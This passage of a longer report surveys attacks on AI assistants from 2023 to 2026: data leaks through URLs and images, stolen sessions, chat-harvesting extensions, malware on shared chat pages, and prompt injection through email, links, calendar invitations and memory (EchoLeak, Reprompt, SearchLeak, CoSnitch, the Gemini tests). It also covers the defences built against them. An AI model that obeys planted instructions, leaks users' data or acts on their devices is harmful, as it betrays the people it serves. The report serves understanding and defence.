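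OpenAI explained in 2026 why it had not settled for a short list of trusted sites, roughly Microsoft's solution. Many reputable sites automatically forward visitors to other addresses, so trusting the first site may not be enough. A strict list would also block many harmless links or trigger warnings about them, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. These objections are reasonable for an assistant that people use to explore the whole web, and they may be why OpenAI wanted a different kind of check. They don't explain why ChatGPT had no check for eight months.

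### Allowing only addresses that are already public

OpenAI published the design of its stronger check in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, with an accompanying post by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell on 28 January 2026. The check now depends on whether the exact address was already public, independently of any user's conversation, and no longer on the site's reputation.

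OpenAI uses a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT opens a page or loads an image automatically, the system checks whether the complete address is in the crawler's records.

If the address is there, ChatGPT can load it. If it isn't, the system treats the address as unverified and either tells the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed, for the rest of that chat.

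The most direct way for a hostile page to make ChatGPT send out the user's home address is to have it compose a new URL containing that address. A crawler with no access to the conversation is very unlikely to have recorded such a URL, so the system won't load it automatically. A published news article has the same URL for every reader and will usually pass. The drawback is that a harmless page may also prompt a warning if the crawler hasn't found it yet.

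OpenAI says this design is meant only to stop an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when the agent fetches something. A web page may still be untrustworthy, deceive the user or contain harmful instructions for the model. OpenAI describes the check as one layer of defense alongside model training, monitoring and continued testing, and expects attackers to adapt.

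Rehberger agreed that the problem was not solved. He wrote that small leaks were still possible, but that the new check made attacks more complex and was a significant improvement. He was also concerned that OpenAI might not use the check everywhere. A developer working on a new feature might not know it existed, and OpenAI had already released apps without the earlier version.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the check, by then called Safe Url, also covered page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. OpenAI wrote that most of the attempts it knew of to steal data from ChatGPT failed before reaching the check, because the model refused to cooperate. It gave no figures for how many failed this way or how often Safe Url stopped the rest.

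Anthropic uses a similar rule for the tool Claude uses to read web pages. The tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic has since removed the exception. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally.

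Problems with ChatGPT's display continued after the paper. In May 2026, the security company Permiso showed that text on a web page could add live links and images to ChatGPT's summary of that page. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT loaded the images automatically, and Permiso warned that attackers could use the links for phishing. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described a different route for leaking data, through ChatGPT's previews of HTML pages. The leak worked even in Lockdown Mode, a setting with tighter restrictions, until OpenAI fixed it.

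## Stolen accounts, fake apps and malicious add-ons, 2023 to 2026

A thief who can sign in as the user doesn't need the model to follow a stranger's instructions, which the ChatGPT image leak usually required. Other attackers copy conversations through software that people install themselves, or use an assistant's reputation to persuade them to install malware.

### What a stolen account is worth

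A user's chat history with an assistant may contain medical questions, financial details and proprietary code, according to Koi Security, a company that studies browser extensions and other add-ons. If the user has connected an email account or a file store, a thief may be able to ask the assistant to search that as well. Attackers also resell stolen AI subscriptions or use them themselves, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*.

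Unlike Rehberger's custom GPT, which had to ask its victims for a password, infostealer malware takes saved ones. SC Media reports that infostealers also collect bank card details, cryptocurrency wallet data, browsing history and cookies. The malware sends all this to its operator, and criminals trade the resulting files, called logs, on dark-web markets.

A thief who copies a user's session cookie can often enter the account without a password or a two-step login code. The website gives the browser this cookie when the user signs in, and uses it to recognize on each later visit that the user has already logged in.

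### Group-IB's count of ChatGPT logins

The best-known figure on stolen AI logins comes from the cybersecurity company Group-IB, which reported on 20 June 2023 that it had found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT credentials in logs that criminals traded between June 2022 and May 2023. Greenberg's *Over 100k ChatGPT Credentials Found on Dark Web* reports that the monthly number rose from 74 in the first month to 26,802 in the last.

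Group-IB counted infected devices, so its figure doesn't show how many of the passwords still worked or whether any buyer opened an account and read the conversations. The figure also isn't evidence of a breach at OpenAI, because the malware took the logins from users' own devices, along with everything else the browser had saved.

The count begins before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Group-IB presumably included logins for OpenAI's website, where people could already use GPT-3. Much of the later growth probably came from more people signing up for ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that thieves had started targeting these accounts.

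The Raccoon infostealer stole by far the most logins, although the group that developed it was much weaker by then. SC Media's explanation is that criminals can keep using an infostealer long after they buy it.

### Hijacked Claude sessions in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that attackers had copied their login sessions and were using up their paid allowance. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* names Vidar, Lumma, StealC and RedLine among the malware responsible.

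*Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's email telling users that one of their computers was "likely infected with infostealer malware, and may have been for some time". Anthropic did not think phones or tablets were involved, and had no reason to believe the malware was related to Claude.

Two-step login gave these users little protection because, as Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) points out, the attackers stole sessions that were already logged in. Like two-step login, passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on the user's device, make it harder to log in as someone else but don't protect a session after the login.

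Victims of the theft could lose money as well as usage. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) notes that an attacker could run up extra charges on accounts with usage credits or automatic reload. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes a related scam that exploited saved payment details and gift subscriptions. Some of those scammers got in with passwords leaked in earlier breaches, an attack that two-step login is good at stopping.

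Anthropic signed the affected users out, deleted their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. Signing out makes the stolen session useless, and deleting the card limits what anyone who breaks in later can spend. But ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, warned in *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* that the malware stays on the computer and may steal the new session too. It advised users to remove the malware and change their passwords from a clean device.

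### Fake ChatGPT tools

When ChatGPT became popular, many people looked for an app or browser extension that would give them access to it, and criminals supplied fake ones. On 3 May 2023, Meta (2023) reported around ten malware families that had used ChatGPT and similar themes as lures since March. Criminals hid some of the malware in browser extensions on official web stores and promoted these extensions on social media and in sponsored search results. A few of the extensions did offer ChatGPT, probably to avoid making the stores suspicious.

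Axios' *Meta finds more than 1,000 domains sharing ChatGPT-themed malware* (2023) reports that many of the fake extensions collected Facebook logins, which the criminals used to take over accounts. The criminals were mostly not after the victims' chats.

Meta blocked more than 1,000 malicious links from being shared on its platforms and passed them to other companies. Meta counted unique web addresses, many of which can share one domain, though Axios called them "domains". A count of addresses or domains does not measure the number of victims. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT and other AI-themed lures used to deliver malicious software* reports that the security company Check Point found 13,296 new domains related to ChatGPT or OpenAI registered between January and April 2023, and that one in 25, or about 530, was malicious or potentially so.

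The same method later worked with newer products. Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* describes a campaign, discovered by the security firm Cyderes, that used fake Anthropic websites to infect first-time users of Claude Code. The targets included teachers and small business owners, who rarely have a security team. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* reports another case, in which a sponsored Google result for Claude plugins led to a site linked to an infostealer. The ad ran even though Google had verified the advertiser's identity. Google removed the ad and suspended the account after a user reported it.

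### Extensions that copied conversations

A browser extension may have permission to read every page its user opens. The connection between the browser and ChatGPT is encrypted, but an extension works inside the browser, where the conversation is readable.

Urban VPN Proxy was a free browser extension that promised privacy. It had six million users on Chrome and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after reviewing an extension. On 9 July 2025 its developer released an update that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Existing users received the new code automatically, because browsers update extensions by themselves.

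Koi Security discovered the copying that December. It continued even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. Urban VPN also advertised an "AI protection" feature that warned people who were about to give a chatbot personal data, but the extension sent the developer the whole conversation whether or not this feature was on.

Koi found the same code in three other products from the developer. The four products had more than eight million users across the Chrome and Edge stores. This total is the sum of the stores' own figures, so it counts people with more than one of the products more than once, and it includes people who never used an AI assistant.

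Urban VPN had disclosed some of this. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) quotes a privacy policy, updated two weeks before the release, which said the company would collect prompts and answers and that it shared raw browsing data with BIScience, an affiliated company that turns such data into commercial insights. But the extension's Chrome store page said the developer did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses, and the setup screen presented the monitoring as protection. People who had installed the extension before July never saw that screen. Koi pointed out that Google's rules forbid developers from passing user data to data brokers.

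Google's review therefore failed to protect users for five months. The extensions were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December and from the Edge store by 23 December, soon after Koi published its findings. Koi could not tell whether Google or the developer had removed them from the Chrome store, though Google had taken away their "Featured" badges the day before.

Less than a week later, on 29 December, the security company OX Security reported two more extensions to Google. Both imitated a legitimate product that adds an AI sidebar to the browser. Their sidebars worked, but every 30 minutes the extensions also sent the user's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations, and the address of every open tab, to an outside server. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* puts their user counts at more than 600,000 and 300,000, and one had a "Featured" badge.

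These extensions did ask for consent, but only to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". Microsoft later found that updates switched the collection back on for people who had declined it. Microsoft also detected activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 organisations that use its cloud services. In some cases, an AI browser agent had downloaded one of the extensions without its user's explicit approval, apparently because the name and description were convincing.

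On 30 December, Google was still reviewing OX's report and both extensions were still available. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that they were gone, and Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) confirmed this on 27 January, so the removal came at most about four weeks later. Removing an extension from a store prevents new installations but does not recover the conversations already taken.

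Researchers at Secure Annex had by then named the practice "prompt poaching", according to Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users*. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* reported that another extension, Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, with about 100,000 users, was secretly collecting conversations from nine AI platforms.

### Malware instructions on shared chat pages

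ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users publish a conversation at a public link. The page is on the developer's website, so a stranger's text appears under a name that readers trust. Attackers began using these pages to tell readers to install malware, and then promoted the pages in Google's search results.

The security company Huntress investigated one such infection on 5 December 2025. A Mac user had searched for how to clear disk space and opened a shared ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results. The conversation contained instructions and a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac program for running typed commands. The command installed an infostealer called AMOS.

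macOS did not warn the user. Gatekeeper, the feature that checks downloaded apps, does not inspect commands that people paste into Terminal. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* therefore doesn't blame the victim for carelessness, since sensible people do copy commands from help pages. Huntress found matching instructions on Grok and got the same results from several similar searches, which suggests a deliberate campaign. It did not estimate the number of victims.

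Accounts differ on how the pages ranked so high. Huntress thought the attackers had manipulated Google's ranking, but Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) attributes it to paid advertisements. Both may be right about different pages. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) reports that Kaspersky found a similar campaign that month, which used paid ads to promote a shared chat posing as an installation guide to OpenAI's Atlas browser.

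Trend Micro tracked a larger campaign from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The attackers bought Google ads aimed at people looking for Claude, ChatGPT Codex and other AI tools. At first the ads led to fake download pages on a free hosting service. On 6 May the attackers began sending people to shared conversations on claude.ai, and from 21 May Trend Micro saw them use only these conversations.

After this change, the usual advice to check a page's address no longer helped, because the address was genuine. The conversations impersonated Apple Support, among others, and recommended a command that installed MacSync, another infostealer.

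Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* refers to "over 2,000 victims", but its detailed figures, which total about 2,530, count hits on the malicious pages. Many visitors may have left without running the command, and some may have visited more than once. The figures are more useful for showing where the attackers aimed their ads, with 30.5% of the traffic coming from Taiwan.

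After Trend Micro's warning, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the conversations and began adding protections to its sharing feature. Trend Micro doesn't say when it sent the warning, so Anthropic's response time is unknown, but the attackers had been using claude.ai for at least five weeks. Trend Micro wanted Anthropic to look for shared chats that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from ads, and Google to vet such ads more strictly.

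Some lures of this kind contain no command. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), from Azerbaijan's national computer emergency team, describes a shared ChatGPT page that displayed a false outage notice with instructions to download a desktop app, which was malware.

### Malicious skills and the Nx compromise

Agents can also run add-ons. Users can add abilities to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, by installing "skills", packages of written instructions and sometimes code. People share them on a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi's researchers examined 2,857 skills there and identified 341 as malicious. Most came from a single campaign, and some of its skills included instructions for Mac users to install a supposed requirement that was actually AMOS.

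About a week later, OpenClaw announced that it would scan the skills on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Scanning is good at finding known infostealers but less reliable at catching a skill whose harmful part is an instruction to the agent written in ordinary language.

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. The code searched the programmer's computer for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon Q, and directed any it found to look for valuable files.

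The attackers' code was already running on the computer with the programmer's permissions, so it could give the assistant instructions as the programmer would, and the attackers did not need to hide them in a document. The code then posted the stolen secrets publicly on the victim's own GitHub account, where other criminals could also find them. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets.

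npm removed the packages within hours, and GitHub took down the public copies the next day. Victims still had to replace every exposed password and token, because anyone might have copied them in the meantime. The attackers had published the packages with a stolen token, so the Nx team changed its publishing process to stop relying on such tokens and required two-step login.

### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

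The flaw that Check Point made public in September 2026 was in OpenAI's own systems. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed environment that should have no contact with other users' containers or the open internet. When the code needed extra software, OpenAI supplied it through an internal service. Every container could reach that service, and Check Point found that one account's container could leave messages there for another account's container to read.

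An attacker could therefore leave instructions on the service and collect stolen data from the same place. The victim first had to use a prompt written by the attacker, or open a conversation the attacker had shared, that told ChatGPT to look there. ChatGPT would then carry out the attacker's task with the victim's permissions while answering the victim's question as usual. The attack used prompt injection, but it could cross from one account to another only because OpenAI's separation of the containers had failed.

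In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. Chat history and files were also at risk. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible clue was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data.

OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the internal service out of use. This closed the channel for all users without requiring them to install or change anything. Neither medianet nor TechRadar reports how long the fix took.

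TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes only Check Point's own test, though its headline suggests that strangers had read people's mail. Check Point told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a compromise of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that both cases began with the same shared service. Neither article reports that anyone used the weakness to steal from a ChatGPT user.

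## Assistants that read mail and files, 2024 to 2026

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had to use a prompt or open a conversation that the attacker had written. Neither is necessary when an assistant can read the user's inbox, because it may retrieve an attacker's email while answering an unrelated question. Calendars and shared files carry the same risk, since outsiders can send invitations and share documents.

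More data is also at risk, because an attacker who steers the assistant can reach any company mail or document that the user is allowed to see.

### Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024

Slack, a workplace messaging service, offered an assistant called Slack AI that answered users' questions using the messages they could see. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that a member of a workspace could post instructions for Slack AI in a public channel and wait for a colleague to ask about something in a private channel. Slack AI's answer could then include a link that, if clicked, sent the private information to the attacker. In PromptArmor's example, that information was a secret key for another service.

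Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all members of a workspace were meant to be able to search its public channels. This did not address PromptArmor's complaint, which was about what happened to private data once the assistant had read a public message. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, six days after its first report. Slack then deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

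The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, which limited the danger to insiders and people who had already broken in. PromptArmor warned, without having tested it, that outsiders might also be able to attack, because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files and an employee might upload a hostile document from outside.

Microsoft 365 Copilot already lacked that limit, because it read email. In February 2024, Rehberger found that a stranger's email or document could make Copilot search for other messages the user had not asked about and put their contents into a link. The user still had to click the link for the contents to leak. Rehberger's attacks stopped working after Microsoft's fix in July, but he could not tell what Microsoft had changed.

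### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, discovered the next attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. The attack worked without requiring the user to click anything. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions and put sensitive information into the address of an image. The app then loaded the image, which sent the information out.

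Microsoft had protections against each stage of this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, explain how they failed one after another:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. It did not flag the email, which read like an ordinary message to its human recipient.
- An output filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
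- A Content Security Policy, the kind of browser rule that had protected Bing Chat in 2023, blocked images from unknown servers. However, it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites, and this service passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The employee would have had little chance of noticing, because Copilot's answer did not mention the email and the only visible sign might have been what looked like a broken image.

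Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had begun working on a fix by April and fully deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs published its research.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical CVSS score of 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that both records describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network without privileges or any action by the victim. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used EchoLeak.

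EchoLeak was zero-click, but it worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. People who use an assistant every day will ask such a question sooner or later, and they cannot reasonably avoid it.

Before EchoLeak, researchers had already demonstrated data leaks from working products, including automatic ones from Bing Chat and ChatGPT. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a working product. Aim Labs also stole nothing from a customer. Ravia (2025), writing for Aim Labs in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, presented the attack as a new technique. He named it an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside an organisation causes the model to use privileged data from inside it. According to Information Security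 Buzz, Aim Labs wanted a precise term that would help people build specific defences, as "stack overflow" had done for an older class of flaw. Willison (2025), writing under the same title, saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that had already affected a dozen products, and as another case of his "lethal trifecta".

Willison's description fits the mechanism better. EchoLeak was still a more serious warning than the earlier cases, because Microsoft had built defences specifically against this kind of attack and a single email got past all of them.

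The case study is less reliable on what would have stopped EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and ran no experiments, so their comparison of defences is a reasoned guess. They expect that tighter limits on which addresses the app may contact would block the automatic leak. They also write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their own table lists this measure as failing to stop the leak. Such a rule would also make Copilot less useful, since much relevant information comes from outside. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

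### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Google's Gemini assistants could read a user's calendar, control home devices and, on Android phones, open other apps. On 22 February 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach told Google that an attacker could use a meeting invitation to turn these abilities against the user. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, published that August, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) analysed fourteen threats of this kind.

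The attacker needed only the victim's email address. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add invitations from anyone, and the researchers expected most people to have kept the default. The attacker put instructions in the title of an invitation, and Gemini read them with the rest of the calendar when the victim asked about upcoming events.

The researchers used invitations to open the windows of an apartment and switch on its boiler and lights. On the victim's phone, Gemini started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, and opened a web page that revealed the victim's approximate location. It also deleted a calendar event and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. In another test, Google Assistant read an abusive message aloud. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices.

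Google had tried to keep Gemini's abilities apart by using separate components for the calendar, the home and other services, which only a central model could start. The calendar component therefore couldn't open a window in the user's home. But it passed its output, including the attacker's text, to the central model, which read the text and started the home component. Tenable later described a similar failure between ChatGPT's main model and its browsing model.

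Nassi and colleagues rated the threats by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risks in cars. They scored each threat's impact on the user's money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept the highest score. Opening a window, for example, counted as critical because someone could use it to photograph the user at home. They scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, including the equipment and skill an attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a rating from very low to critical.

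The paper rated almost every threat "very likely". An attacker needed a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, the victim's address and less than a day. Under the paper's criteria, these requirements average 2.5, just above the "very likely" threshold of 2.4. Small changes in the scoring could therefore lower a threat's likelihood by one category, but every threat rated high or above would still be at least high.

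The researchers concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. The ratings they list give 10 of 14, or 71%, but the difference does not affect their argument. More importantly, their likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts one. The researchers also did not fully demonstrate three of the 14 threats. For disinformation, they relied on someone else's earlier work. They did not stage a phishing attack, but noted that their method for showing the victim a promotional link could also deliver a phishing link. They rated a self-spreading worm as critical, but described it as something attackers could build from the theft of emails.

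Google asked for 90 days to respond and met the researchers in March. Its statement, which it asked them to include in the paper, lists three changes:

- Gemini asks the user to confirm more sensitive actions.
- It handles web addresses more strictly, according to how far Google trusts them.
- Classifiers look for injected instructions.

Google said it had deployed these changes to all users before the researchers published, and had validated them through extensive internal testing. In its statement, Google gave no test results and called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google had described similar protections in a blog post that June, but Nassi and colleagues noted that these had been either ineffective or not yet deployed when they ran their tests.

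The researchers also estimated how much a set of defences they proposed would help, including stricter separation between components and confirmation before Gemini acts on outside data. With these in place, they rated no threat above medium. That rating depends on their own judgement of how hard an attack would become, which gives an average likelihood of 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which a threat stops being "unlikely". One more point on any of the six factors would return most of the medium risks to high.

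### Reprompt

Varonis, a data security company, disclosed the next series of attacks on Microsoft's assistants. The first, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

Many assistants accept links that contain a prompt, so that a website or shortcut can open the assistant with the prompt filled in. In Copilot Personal, opening such a link also submitted the prompt. An attacker could put a prompt in a link to Microsoft's real site and send it to the victim, who only had to click it. The victim did not need to have connected any other accounts.

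In Reprompt, the software presented the attacker's text as the user's own request, whereas EchoLeak's instructions arrived in an email, which Copilot should have treated as information. Labels that help a model tell outside text from the user's words could not have helped against Reprompt, because the attacker's text would have been labeled as the user's.

Copilot had a protection against sending out personal data, and it worked in Varonis' first attempt. But Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that it covered only the first web request, and later requests in the same conversation went through unchecked. The attacker's server could answer each request with another instruction. The theft was hard to investigate because the original link did not show what the attacker would eventually ask for. The theft also continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

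Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Varonis obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Varonis wrote in January that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. In June it updated the same page with a notice about a similar attack on the business product.

### SearchLeak

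The SearchLeak attack affected Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that finds emails, meetings and files across an organisation. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, writes that Varonis was surprised that a link could run a prompt there too, given the extra protections a business product is supposed to have.

Two more protections had to fail before any data could leave. Microsoft converted parts of Copilot's answer that might be dangerous into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the attacker's image before the protection took effect. The Content Security Policy should then have blocked the request, but it allowed Bing addresses, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf.

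In the demonstration, Copilot sent out the title of an email. Email titles often contain one-time login codes, which a thief could use to get into other accounts. Taler warns that an attacker could also have obtained calendar details and files from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document stores.

Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June 2026 as CVE-2026-42824. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company had already fully mitigated the flaw, that nobody was known to have exploited it, and that the CVE was being published for transparency. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click a link. A security team that sorts flaws by CVSS score alone could easily give this one a low priority.

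### CoSnitch and the emailed password

On 18 August 2026, Varonis disclosed a third one-click attack, CoSnitch, again in Copilot Personal. It could take data from accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) stresses that neither Gmail nor its permission system was at fault. The user had allowed Copilot to read the mail, and the attack made Copilot use that permission for the attacker.

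Varonis reported that a link alone now only filled in the prompt, which the user still had to send, but that an undocumented setting removed that step. Varonis learned of the setting from Copilot's answers about why such an attack would not work. Once the prompt ran, Copilot could put the stolen data into a web address and open that address with its ordinary feature for summarising web pages. This looked like any other page request to a company's monitoring software.

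The third flaw resembled the ChatGPT memory attack of 2024. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, the page could add an attacker's instructions to Copilot's memory. The instructions would stay there until the user found and deleted them, even if the user changed their password or signed out of every device. Varonis showed that a planted memory could lead Copilot to describe a known security flaw as harmless.

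Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025, about eight months before Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft credited three people with the discovery, including one of its own employees, and recorded no exploitation. It gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's, even though both needed one click and SearchLeak could reach any company file the victim had access to. CoSnitch scored higher because CVSS also counts damage to data and service, and Microsoft judged that CoSnitch could seriously alter data and disrupt the service, whereas SearchLeak could only reveal information.

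CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot, though Varonis presents it as a threat to enterprises. A company would have been exposed mainly through employees who had connected their personal Copilot to accounts containing work data.

### Did the fixes reach the underlying weakness?

Critics often say that each of these repairs blocked one route of attack but left the underlying weakness in place. After reading the Gemini research, Schneier (2025) argued in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that prompt injection is a "fundamental property of current LLM technology" and that developers cannot block these attacks as a class.

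| Attack | Product | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's 2024 leak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email or document | Link the user clicked | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Prompt in a link | Web request by Copilot | August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 |
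| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompt in a link | Image, relayed by Bing | Not published | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Prompt in a link | Web request by Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

The strongest evidence for the criticism is the similarity between EchoLeak and SearchLeak. In both, the browser rule permitted a Microsoft service that would fetch any address it was given. Whatever Microsoft did about Teams in 2025, Bing could still be used in the same way a year later. Prompts in links also kept working in one product or another until August 2026.

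The dates weaken the criticism a little. Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft had finished patching Reprompt, and Taler does not say when he found SearchLeak, so neither attack necessarily bypassed a finished patch. Several attack paths may have been open at once, and Microsoft may have closed them as reports came in.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws in the business and consumer versions of Copilot, which Rehberger reported in 2025 and Microsoft has since patched. One leaked data through previews of HTML pages, the same feature that later let data out of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Another allowed an attack to persist through memory. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records an "AI command injection" flaw from March 2026, and Microsoft published an advisory for another information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 7 May.

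These attacks exploited different weaknesses. EchoLeak, the Gemini invitations and CoSnitch's memory flaw worked because a model followed instructions in content it was supposed to treat as information, and no developer has a complete remedy for that. The one-click attacks began with an ordinary design mistake, in which the assistant ran a prompt from a link without asking the user. Microsoft can correct that completely by always waiting for the user to press Enter. Taler points out that the timing error and the Bing relay in SearchLeak also belong to classes of web flaw that long predate AI assistants. He adds that the attack needed all of its parts, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

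Google's response to the calendar research also did more than block one route of attack, because it included requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. These requests can protect the user whichever message carried the malicious instruction, and even if the model has failed to detect the attack, but only if the user reads them.

A fix in one company's product does not protect users of other products. Ravia had warned that the weakness behind EchoLeak might appear in other assistants that retrieve documents, and researchers soon demonstrated it in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool with an attack called ShadowLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an email with hidden instructions caused the tool to search a connected Gmail inbox and send data to an outside address. The attack succeeded in every one of the researchers' repeated tests.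 The request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the browser or security software on the user's computer.

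## Training and filtering against injected instructions, 2024 to 2026

Many of the fixes to ChatGPT and Copilot blocked a route by which data left the assistant. Developers have also tried to stop attacks earlier, when the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction. They can change how the model responds to such text or use a separate program to detect it. These defences often work well against known attacks, but researchers who design attacks for a particular defence have usually got past it.

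### Marking outside text and ranking its sources

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt, so developers can use them in an existing product without retraining the model. In spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, the assistant's software puts marks around outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. This is a more developed form of the delimiters that Willison criticised in 2023. In prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction the model reads should be the user's.

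OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, trains the model to follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool output, when they conflict. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains instructions to do something else, the model should still write the summary. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, point out that this training relies on the model to apply the ranking. Unlike newer limits on tools and data flow, it does not separately restrict an agent's actions.

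### Training on examples of attacks

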